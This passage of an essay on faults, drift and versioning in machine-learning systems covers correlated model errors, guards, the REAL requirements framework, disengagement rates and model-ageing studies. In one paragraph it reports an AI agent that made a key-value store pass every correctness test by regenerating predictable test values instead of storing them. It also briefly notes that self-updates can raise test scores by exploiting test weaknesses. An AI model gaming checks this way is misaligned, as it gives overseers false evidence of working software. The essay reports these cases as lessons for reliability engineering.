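Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. With better models, a vote may therefore have fewer errors to correct but be less likely to correct them.

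Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much of the expected benefit of voting remains when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among the programs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting produced 24% of the expected gain. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. These results are only indirect evidence about voting between learned models, because the voters were generated programs, but they agree with the direct measurements.

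Redundancy works better against damage to a single model. Machida reports simulator experiments in which researchers randomly changed the parameters of object-detection models. A system of three models could tolerate one damaged model, and regularly replacing the models with healthy copies brought the collision rate to 0% on every route tested. However, a healthy copy has all the weaknesses the original had after training, so replacement helps with a flipped bit but not with the faults that Myllyaho and colleagues attribute to the paradigm.

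### Guards that rely less on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) also conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that fault prevention can't be the main strategy for learned systems. Their reason is different from that of Myllyaho and colleagues, and stronger, because they need to claim only that nobody can currently show that a model's faults are rare enough for a dangerous task, not that every model is faulty.

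Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system is extremely reliable. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. To show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for roughly a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Makers of conventional systems examine the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults, and then a feasible amount of testing is enough. Engineers can't do the same for a learned model because they don't understand its inner workings well enough. Better understanding would weaken this argument, but not the claim that models are faulty by paradigm.

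Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want designers to trust the model as little as possible and to surround it with guards, which are components that check its behaviour and intervene when necessary. For example, a learned model can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays inside a permitted block of airspace and overrides the model if it doesn't. This guard needs only a small specification, the boundaries of the airspace, and nobody has to define good flying. This is an advantage where a complete specification is impossible. Fault tolerance still needs well-defined safety requirements, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress, because a guard cannot detect an error without them.

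Guards work less well for a vehicle in traffic, because most of them need information about what is on the road. A guard that uses the same list of people as the rest of the vehicle can't protect somebody missing from that list. A guard with its own learned detector may miss the same person. One with a simple conventional sensor is easier to verify, but it may brake late, hard and too often.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine these guards in layers, as nuclear power stations do. These stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system with the strictest guarantees. In a car, different learned detectors and a safety check would handle most situations, and a conventional emergency system would act only when they failed. Bloomfield and Rushby don't multiply the layers' failure rates, because nobody can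 verify that the layers fail independently. They use the extra detectors only to make emergency braking rarer, and the results on voting suggest that this caution is right.

The bus driver is already another kind of guard, because the driver can see the street without the detector. A missing warning is a failure if the system is the detector alone, but if the system includes the bus and its driver, it is an error that the driver can still keep from causing a failure by braking. This protection weakens as drivers learn to rely on the warnings, and it disappears if the company automates the braking and removes the driver. Two practitioners in the Finnish study similarly said that fault tolerance becomes more valuable as fewer people are involved in the process.

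### A word that applies to every model

If every learned model is faulty, calling a particular model faulty doesn't distinguish it from any other. The detector that misses 1.4% of people and one that misses 40% would both be called faulty. Developers could also use the word as an excuse, much as they used "bug" in Nissenbaum's account.

Defenders of the view can answer that the presence of faults never separated good programs from bad ones. Large conventional programs almost always contain faults too, and engineers compare them by how often they fail and how much harm the failures do. The second definition of dependability in the 2004 paper already uses these criteria. Bloomfield and Rushby grade assurance by the failure rate it can support, from about one in a thousand for weak assurance to one in a billion for strong. The detector that misses 1.4% of people is better than the one that misses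 40%, even if both count as faulty.

The more important part of the reply is that if the bus company knows any detector will miss some people, it is responsible for planning for those misses. A bus that has one camera as its only sensor and can't warn the driver when the lens is dirty has a design mistake that somebody can identify and correct. In the 2004 vocabulary this is a vulnerability, which is a kind of fault. The word "fault" can therefore still distinguish good systems from bad ones, even if it can't distinguish good models from bad ones, and the company can't excuse a missing safeguard by saying that all models make errors.

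This reply is good, but on this view the wrong umbrella labels and the unavoidable limits of a camera at night both count as faults, although only the labels call for a correction to the training data. Engineers still need a separate term for mistakes they can remove, or they may build a guard around a problem they could have fixed quickly.

### Catching the detector's four changes

| Change | Kind of misbehaviour | Design most likely to catch it | What may still get through |
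|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Poor-quality inputs | A check for blurred images, with a warning light as the default output | Dirt too light for the check to detect |
| More night buses | Decay through input drift | A monitor of the share of night encounters | Each single miss until the company acts |
| Scooter riders count as people | Systematic error through misuse of results | A regular sample with labels that follow the new duty | Every missed rider before the first sample |
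| Retrained model | Unexpected input-output pairs | A trial of the new model beside the old one | Rare new errors that the trial doesn't include |

Checking the images is a much better way to detect a dirty lens than monitoring the outputs. The detector lists 98.6 of every 100 people at release and 96.5 with a dirty lens. A drop of about 2% would be indistinguishable from the normal day-to-day variation in crowds.

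The scooter riders are the hardest change to catch automatically. They make up 2% of the people on the road both before and after the company takes on its new duty, so the distributions of inputs and outputs don't change. A vote among models that all learned from the old labels would probably miss the riders too. The cause that fits best is misuse of results, because from March the company uses the list to protect people whom the model's developers didn't train it to find. A labelled sample would expose the problem quickly, since 1,000 people would include about 20 riders and the detector would miss about 10 of them. But the labellers would first need to know that riders now count.

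This view helps more in practice with the retrained model than the longer list of faults did. The practitioners advised against replacing a good model outright, and wanted a new version tested alongside the old one over time. Such a trial could show that the old detector misses fewer people by day (1% against 1.5%) and the new one misses fewer at night (2% against 5%). The company could then install an input switch that uses the old model by day and the new one after dark. At the original mix of day and night, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%, which is lower than that of either model alone. With the longer timetable it would be 1.4%, the same as at release, and the drivers would keep the daytime warnings they had learned to trust.

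## The view that a failure must be tied to a time, a version and a current requirement

Suppose the bus company follows the practitioners' advice and runs the old model by day and the new one after dark. A driver then reports that "the detector" missed somebody at dusk. To judge this report, an engineer must know which model was running, whether the lens was clean and what the company required of the detector that day. If the person was riding a scooter, the miss would violate the requirement in March but not in February.

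Several groups of researchers have developed parts of the view that a claim about failure should name the model version, the operating conditions, the period, and the requirement in force at the time. Engineers who accept this view can still use the chain of fault, error and failure, but can't apply it to "the detector" in general.

### Tolerating change as well as faults

For about thirty years, engineers used "resilient" mostly as another word for "fault-tolerant". In *Resilience*, Laprie (2007) distinguished the two by defining a resilient system as one that stays dependable when it faces changes. ReSIST, the European research network whose work he drew on, defines resilience as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes".

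Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, classifies changes by nature, prospect and timing. The nature of a change is functional, environmental or technological. For the detector, the new requirement covering scooter riders is a functional change, the longer night timetable is an environmental one and the retrained model is a technological one. In prospect, a change may be foreseen (a planned new version), foreseeable (new hardware) or unforeseen (a drastic shift in what users ask for). A change may take anywhere from seconds to years.

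A change can cause failures directly, for example when an addition is incompatible with the existing system. But the definition allows failures as long as they stay acceptably rare and mild. Laprie also borrows the ecologist C. S. Holling's observation that a system can be very resilient and still fluctuate greatly. A resilient model can therefore behave differently from year to year, but people need good reasons to trust it each year, and the old reasons may no longer hold. Laprie accordingly wanted engineers to keep verifying systems in operation, partly because continuous change produces configurations that did not exist at release.

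This matters even for models that don't learn in service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for the aircraft, railway and car industries, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, yet it lists resilience among its seven main challenges.

*A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) quotes a later definition of resilience from a research roadmap: "the persistence of reliable requirements satisfaction when facing change". This ties resilience to requirements, but it doesn't help when the requirements themselves have changed.

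### REAL: three things that can be wrong

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, deal with that case in a framework called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). They start from a formula that Zave and Jackson published in 1997:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

- *D* stands for the domain assumptions, which are what people take to be true of the world, such as "pedestrians are visible".
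- *R* stands for the requirements, which are what the people with a stake in the system want, such as "the car does not hit pedestrians".
- *S* is the specification of the machine. In REAL it includes the training data, the learned model, the decision thresholds and the control logic, so it is closer to the system as built than to a written description of it.
- The symbol ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right side.

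In conventional projects, engineers often hold *D* and *R* fixed and work on *S*. REAL lets all three evolve.

The work begins with a diagram that divides the goal "Pedestrians can cross safely" into two subgoals. The model must detect the pedestrian, and the controller must brake. Both subgoals depend on the assumption that the pedestrian is visible.

Engineers then look for conditions that break a requirement. They describe the world with parameters, such as a pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and write a grammar defining the allowed combinations. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar, runs them in a simulator, and favours those that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking. A broken requirement counts as a valid failure only if the scenario lies within the agreed operating domain. Outside it, the failure is "spurious", meaning that it is attributed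 to conditions that violated the assumptions rather than to the system.

Next, the engineers group the valid failures and look for obstacles, which are conditions that prevent a goal from being met. In the braking example, a pedestrian's small size is one obstacle and bad weather is another. The engineers separate the two because the car should have detected a small pedestrian, such as a child, whereas bad weather casts doubt on the assumption that pedestrians are visible.

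A failure is evidence that at least one of the three parts is wrong, and there is a repair for each:

- If the system doesn't do what the requirement needs, engineers change *S*, for instance by retraining the model.
- If the requirement is vague or unrealistic, the people responsible for it rewrite *R*.
- If the assumptions are incomplete, engineers write the missing ones into *D*, which usually redraws the operating domain.

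After any repair, Bennaceur and colleagues check the formula again and resume the search. One repair can create a new violation elsewhere, and they do not claim that the process ever settles. The 2004 taxonomy already allowed the fault to be in the specification, and REAL adds a routine for working out whether the fault is there.

### Five repairs in a simulator

Bennaceur and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated car. The car had a small, widely used object detector to find pedestrians and a fixed program that braked when the detector's confidence was high enough. It performed fairly well with adults but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. With the simulator's fog set to 50%, it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late. They then tried five repairs.

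| Repair | Part changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger detection model | *S* (model) | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55; late braking at short distances persisted |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | *S* (data) | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | *S* (data) | Confidence rose by less than 5%; the failures remained |
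| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | *S* (control) | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits for visibility, delay and confidence | *D* and *R* | No measured effect |

The larger model's delay was probably not the only cause of the late braking, although Bennaceur and colleagues blame it. The delay rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The 1,000 extra examples alone removed every collision in the normal-weather scenarios they retested, so their conclusion that the case needed coordinated repairs at several levels is also doubtful.

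The original fog experiment also had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest had five too, a car that failed 45% of the time would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all five.

Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare REAL with another process and that no actual stakeholders took part. The lack of stakeholders matters more for this view, because the researchers themselves decided that 50% fog was inside the operating domain and extreme fog was outside it, and that decision determines which collisions count as failures. The evaluation shows that engineers can carry out the steps, but not whether a manufacturer, a regulator and a pedestrian would agree on which conditions the domain should include.

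### From counts to rates

REAL helps engineers work out what a failure means, but not how often failures happen. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) addresses the second question. It holds that a reliability claim must state together a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. Anyone who changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the documents a system searches must record the change and retest whatever it affects.

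The evidence also needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or calls to a tool. Without one, nobody can calculate a rate from a list of incidents. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) that four companies reported while testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
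|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be chance) |

Waymo has the best rate of the four despite having the worst count, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with about 98,000 for Zoox's.

The last column comes from a model in which the expected number of disengagements in month *t* is the miles driven that month × e^(*α* + *βt*). Here *α* is the company's starting level and *β* is its trend, so a negative *β* means the rate is falling. The simplest version of the model assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent random events would. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much, and once Pan and colleagues allow for this, they can't distinguish its apparent improvement from chance. They recommend that a company in this position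 keep monitoring rather than report progress.

They warn that disengagements are an imperfect measure, because a car can behave dangerously without anybody taking over. Their analysis also falls short of their own standard by recording the company and the month but not the software version, so it can't show which update made Cruise's cars better.

### Two versions, three answers

An invented example shows why the version and the conditions both matter. A firm runs driverless shuttles, each with a supervisor on board who takes over when the shuttle does something wrong. The firm replaces version 1 with version 2 at the end of June.

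| | Version 1, January–June | Version 2, July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by day | 18 in 180,000 km | 6 in 60,000 km |
| Takeovers at night | 12 in 20,000 km | 16 in 40,000 km |
| All takeovers | 30 in 200,000 km | 22 in 100,000 km |
| Rate by day, per 10,000 km | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate at night, per 10,000 km | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Overall rate, per 10,000 km | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The number of takeovers per kilometre rose by almost half, although a manager might announce an improvement because the count fell from 30 to 22. Version 2 is as good as version 1 by day and apparently better at night. The overall rate rose because the share of night driving went from 10% to 40%. With that much night driving, version 1 would have had 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 6.0 = 3.0 takeovers per 10,000 km.

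If the firm's limit is 2 takeovers per 10,000 km, version 1 stayed within it in the first half of the year and version 2 exceeded it in the summer. Both statements are true, but the firm would make its service worse if it went back to version 1 because of them.

Even the improvement at night is uncertain. If the two versions were equally good at night, a split of the 28 night takeovers at least this favourable to version 2 would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

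### An update is a repair that needs its own evidence

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems because developers intend each release to outperform the last. Pan and colleagues also class an update as a repair, whether it retrains the model or tightens a rule about what the system may do. But they want engineers to check whether the repair worked, by comparing *N*(*t*), the number of failures up to time *t*, before and after the update, taking exposure into account.

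Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to systems that change themselves. A self-update can damage existing abilities, or raise the system's test score by exploiting a weakness in the test. Pan and colleagues therefore want each retained update to have a version number, an independent test and a comparison of failures before and after. They also want a person to confirm any change with serious consequences.

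The rule is hard to follow when updates are frequent. To show with 95% confidence that a version meets the limit of 2 takeovers per 10,000 km, the shuttle firm needs about 15,000 km without a single takeover. Its shuttles drive about 1,100 km a day, so this takes two weeks at best. If the software changed every night, no version would run long enough to collect that much data. The firm would have to update less often, test more before each release, or pool data from several versions and assume that they are similar. Pan and colleagues suggest statistical models that include the version as a factor, but these need detailed field records, which hardly exist yet for AI agents that use tools. Most of the agent studies they cite are preprints that rely on simulated tasks or on faults the researchers inserted.

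### Copies that drift apart

A version number identifies a system only if all copies with that number are the same. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, examine medical systems for which this is not true. A "locked" system stops learning before hospitals use it, while an "adaptive" one keeps learning from their patients. When they wrote, regulators had approved only locked systems.

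Adaptive systems vary in two ways. *Diachronic evolution* is change over time, so the same copy may respond differently to the same input in January and in June. *Synchronic variation* is difference between copies at the same moment. For example, if two hospitals install identical software and each copy learns from local patients, the same patient record may eventually produce different outputs at the two sites because the hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and ways of collecting data.

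Two copies of an adaptive system can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose copies at two hospitals estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital within a month, and for identical records the first gives 20% and the second 12%. Both can be accurate if the second hospital arranges better care at home and the record doesn't mention it. But if the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, at most one of two conflicting answers is right. A claim that an adaptive system failed therefore has to name the copy, and sometimes the place where people used it.

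Hatherley and Sparrow are mainly concerned with how this variation affects patients and doctors. A doctor who works at two hospitals may not know how far to trust either hospital's copy. A copy can undergo "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old, and its performance suddenly drops. Regulators would have to monitor every copy, and the chance that one will go badly wrong rises with the number of copies.

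Developers can sometimes use federated learning, in which the sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data, to keep the copies from diverging. But some hospitals can't afford the equipment, and a shared model may serve an unusual group of patients less well than a local one. Hatherley and Sparrow offer ethical arguments and don't measure how quickly real copies diverge.

### Planned changes and new systems

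Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. In an early proposal, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of adaptive medical systems for a protocol setting out how the system would change, within what limits, and how they would control the risks. Hatherley and Sparrow sympathise with critics who found that the proposal gave little indication of how performance would be monitored, and even suggested that manufacturers could do the monitoring themselves.

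The idea now takes the form of the *predetermined change control plan*. A US law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise such a plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, a plan should contain three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

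Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change made after release is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or changes its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

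Under both sets of rules, the size of a change matters less than whether the maker planned and documented it beforehand. A complete retraining can be a planned change, while a small adjustment that gives the product a new use may require a new assessment. The bus detector isn't a medical device, and vehicles mostly have their own European safety rules, but the company could make the same distinction. Retraining every spring would be a planned change if the company had described the retraining and its tests in advance. The duty to scooter riders would probably change the detector's purpose.

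Rules about modifications don't apply to the longer night timetable, because nobody changed the detector. Such rules can't address input drift or concept drift, so a regulator also has to require monitoring.

### Can a company define its failures away?

Critics can object that this view lets a company turn any failure into a success by revising the requirement afterwards. REAL seems especially open to this objection because it treats a rewritten requirement or a narrower operating domain as a legitimate repair.

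Recording dates answers part of the objection. Suppose the detector misses 2.6% of people from March to May, and on 1 June the company raises its limit from 2% to 3%. Because the new limit doesn't apply to the spring, the record shows that the detector broke the 2% limit for three months and has met the 3% limit since June.

Narrowing the operating domain is a repair only if the company also stops using the detector outside it. Otherwise the misses outside the domain continue, and the company just no longer counts them.

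Revising a requirement can also expose a failure. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated each one when a test requested it. The written requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supplied. If nobody could revise the requirements afterwards, this useless program would count as a success.

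Krentsel and colleagues explain the case by separating the recorded requirements from what the responsible people actually want, which they call intent. This resembles the 2004 paper's distinction between specification and function. Krentsel and colleagues add that a system can be acceptable on release and become unacceptable later because the intent or the world changes.

However, intent has no authoritative written form, so someone has to state it, and a company could misstate its own past intentions. Krentsel and colleagues leave the decision to people with the authority to judge the system's behaviour. They also want a versioned argument for the system's safety that lists its evidence, assumptions, owners and the conditions that would invalidate it. After a failure, the first step is to preserve the evidence, and the next is to decide whether to change the program, the requirements, the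 assumptions about the world or the tests.

A requirement needs two dates, one for when it began to apply and one for when somebody wrote it down. People had always wanted the key-value store to keep its values, but they wrote this down only after the failure. With a single date, a company could claim that any requirement it had neglected to write down was new.

These replies work if the company keeps its old records and somebody outside the development team approves the revisions. They don't stop the company from choosing a lax limit for the future. A dated record shows what the limit was and who chose it, but regulators and the public should decide whether missing 3% of pedestrians is acceptable.

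### The detector's record

With versions, conditions and dates attached, the four changes to the bus company's detector look like this:

| Change | Version and conditions | Limit and period | Result | Part to revise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Old model, dirty lens | 2%, until somebody cleans the lens | Broken (3.5%) | *D* if it assumed a clean lens, otherwise *S* |
| More night buses | Old model, 60% of people by day | 2%, from the first day of the new timetable | Broken (2.6%) | *D*, which assumed 90% by day |
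| Scooter riders count as people | Old model, same streets | 2% without riders until the end of February, with riders from March | Met (1.4%), then broken (about 2.4%) | *S*, to meet the new *R* |
| Retrained model | New model, 90% of people by day | 2%, from the day of installation | Met (1.55%) | None |

In the night bus example, the formula no longer holds once the company corrects *D* to include the new mix of day and night. The company still has to choose a repair.

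The entry for the scooter riders assumes that the duty began in March. If the duty already existed and the company only wrote it down in March, the detector also violated its limit in February.

The retrained model passes, but this must be judged from its own results, because the old model's 1.4% is not evidence of how the new one performs. If the company now requires each new version to perform at least as well during the day as the previous one, a similar decline next spring will be a failure.

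## Is a change in behaviour a fault? Evidence from models measured over time

The bus company's old detector missed 1.4% of people at release and 2.6% after the night timetable grew. People can accept both numbers and still disagree about where the fault lies. One engineer blames the change in conditions, because the buses now meet more people in the dark. Another blames the model, which was always poor at night. A manager blames the lack of retraining for the new timetable. When a system gets worse just after an update is released, people also suspect the update.

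The company can test some of these claims by running the retrained model on the same encounters as the old one. When 60% of people are encountered by day, the retrained model misses 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 1.7%, of them. An update would have removed 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points by which the miss rate rose. The other 0.3 points would remain with either model.

Many studies lack this comparison. They track a model over time and find that it gets worse, but a harder task, a fragile model or a missing update could each explain the decline.

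### How models aged in 128 tests

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, an influential early study of decay, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) collected 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, patients' waiting times at four hospital facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they trained four standard types of model: a penalised linear regression, a neural network, and two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and a gradient-boosting model). This gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. They kept only datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, and only models that predicted well at first.

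They then ran 20,000 simulated releases with random dates. Each model learned from the year before its release and faced new data some days or months later. The measure of decay was the relative error:

*E*(*dT*) = *MSE*(*t*₀ + *dT*) ÷ *MSE*(*t*₀)

Here *t*₀ is the release date, *dT* is the model's age, and *MSE* is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A value of 1 means the model's error is the same as at release, and 2 means it has doubled.

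Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the pairs. They don't state how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count, so the figure may include many small losses. Some models worsened slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then broke down suddenly. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed, but individual errors became much less predictable.

The neural network began to fail after about a year, while the linear model stayed accurate on the same weather data. Vela and colleagues concluded from such cases that the causes of ageing should be corrected "in the models themselves, and not in the data".

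That conclusion is too strong. A fixed model's expected error is its average error over all combinations of input and correct output, weighted by how often each occurs. It can change only if those frequencies change, so a fixed model can't decay in an unchanged world. Random release dates, which Vela and colleagues thought would minimise the effect of drift, only average out events tied to a particular moment. If the correct outputs shift a little every month, every model is twelve months out of date a year after its release, whatever the release date.

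The weather example supports the weaker claim that the choice of model determines how much a given change in the world degrades performance. This fits the view that wrong outputs come from a functional insufficiency. Here the insufficiency is the neural network's sensitivity, and the drift supplies the triggering conditions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan et al., 2025) later used "AI aging" to mean a decline caused by shifts in the data, which is nearly the reverse of what Vela and colleagues meant.

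### The steadiest model may be the worst one

Newer measurements confirm that different types of models decay at different speeds. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on every period before and after it. They define decay as a model's average score on the period it was trained through minus its average score on later periods.

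One task was to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. The best convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were about 93% accurate on portraits from the training period and 79% on later ones, a loss of almost 14 points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, which treats the image as a list of numbers, lost only 7.1 points, but it started at 69.3% and fell to about 62%.

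The model with the least decay made nearly twice as many mistakes on later years (38% against 21%). An engineer who treated decay as the fault and chose the model with the least of it would have made the service worse. Laprie's definition of resilience avoids this mistake because it requires that trust in the service be justified, and consistently poor performance doesn't justify trust.

The same comparison on other data gave smaller differences. When models predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, error grew by up to 0.128 for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and by 0.075 to 0.089 for the simplest trained models. When models sorted scientific papers into seven subjects, nearly all of them, whatever their type, lost about 3 points from a starting score of 97 or 98. Holzinger and Colletti think that the general-purpose language model on which all these classifiers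 are built already covered the vocabulary of later papers, so scores fell little over time.

The models differ in size as well as in type, and Holzinger and Colletti ran no significance tests. Their decay score also compares different years, so it includes any change in how hard the photographs were to classify.

### An old model beside a newborn one

A medical study avoids that last problem by holding the test year fixed. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, examined models that predict suicide attempts among patients with mental health diagnoses, using records from a large hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared each old model with a "newborn" one trained in the same year as the test:

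ageing after Δ years = average of (*AUC*ₜ − *AUC*ₜ₋Δ) ÷ (*AUC*ₜ − 0.5)

*AUC* is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide than for one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. *AUC*ₜ is the score of the newborn model and *AUC*ₜ₋Δ is the score of the model trained Δ years earlier, both tested on patients from year *t*. If the newborn model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old one has lost 0.03 of the newborn model's 0.30 advantage over guessing, or 10%.

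The older models performed worse than the newborn model. If suicide attempts had only become harder to predict, both would have declined and the difference between them would have been about zero. Ordinary models trained on all the data up to a given year lost about 5% in performance after two years and 12% after eight. Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight. These percentages are a fair estimate of how much performance is lost when a model isn't updated.

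Xiong and colleagues also tested their own training method, which looks for a model that would still do well under the worst plausible mixture of past and present patterns. Its models lost only 7.65% after eight years, also without retraining. Part of the 12% loss was therefore avoidable on the day of training, so that loss doesn't establish that the missing update was the fault. A more cautious method lost even less, about 5%, but its weakest newly trained model scored 0.721, against 0.833 for theirs, so in this study too some of the stability came from a low start.

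Part of the "changed world" in these records was a change in how diagnoses were coded. During the period, American hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnostic codes, and the researchers used such codes both as inputs and to identify suicide attempts. A model can therefore get worse at predicting what the record contains while the patients stay much the same. In the longer list of faults, this is a problem with the data supply, and an engineer might repair it by translating the codes.

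### Could anybody have supplied the update?

It seems unfair to blame a company for not making an update that nobody could have made. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether a model's future parameters can be predicted from its past ones. In their opening example, a news-summarising model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity 30% higher in later months than one updated every month. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text.) They tried to close such gaps without new data, by averaging past versions of a model or by extending the trend between them. Across tasks from news to satellite images, no method consistently did better than the latest available model.

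On this evidence, a model that is out of date in March usually had no fault in January that its makers could have removed by forecasting. A missing update becomes a plausible fault only once new data exist that somebody could have used. The scheduling mistake then has a date, as it must under the view that ties failures to times and versions.

Some models would have benefited from an update much more than others. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which suggests that some signals had come to predict the opposite of what they predicted in training. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss each time, so the missing update is a good explanation for the decline.

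Retraining on a fixed schedule works less well for the security programs in *DRIFT* (2026), which are meant to recognise web addresses that malicious software generates automatically. Detectors trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. A company that retrained every January would still have missed many attacks by the following winter. It could retrain more often, but attackers keep inventing new ways to generate addresses, and a detector can't learn from examples that don't exist yet. The company therefore needs some protection that doesn't depend on the model being current.

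A system can also change while its model stays the same. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks, often keep notes from one session to the next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that agents can degrade even when the model's parameters are frozen, because their stored memory drifts as they compress, revise and maintain it. This closely resembles software ageing in the 2004 taxonomy. The repair is to clean the memory, since retraining the model would not change it.

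### A test that contained only primes

The natural way to measure change in an updated model is to compare its versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models had to say whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used 500 numbers for this task, and the result made headlines. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of the numbers correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

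All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. They judged that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that each model's guess had changed between versions.

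Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, which altered the result considerably:

| Accuracy of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| Revised test, with instructions to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| Revised test, without those instructions | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 points |

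On the revised test, the June version answered "composite" for almost 99% of the numbers, so its 51.1% accuracy is about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. The March version did better than the criticism implied. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall.

The two sides disagree about the composites because they chose different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A program that called a number composite only if it was divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would score about 91% on the revised test but get every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong.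 The March version's 84% is therefore evidence that it did something useful, but weak evidence that it could test whether a number is prime.

### Why a changed answer doesn't prove a lost ability

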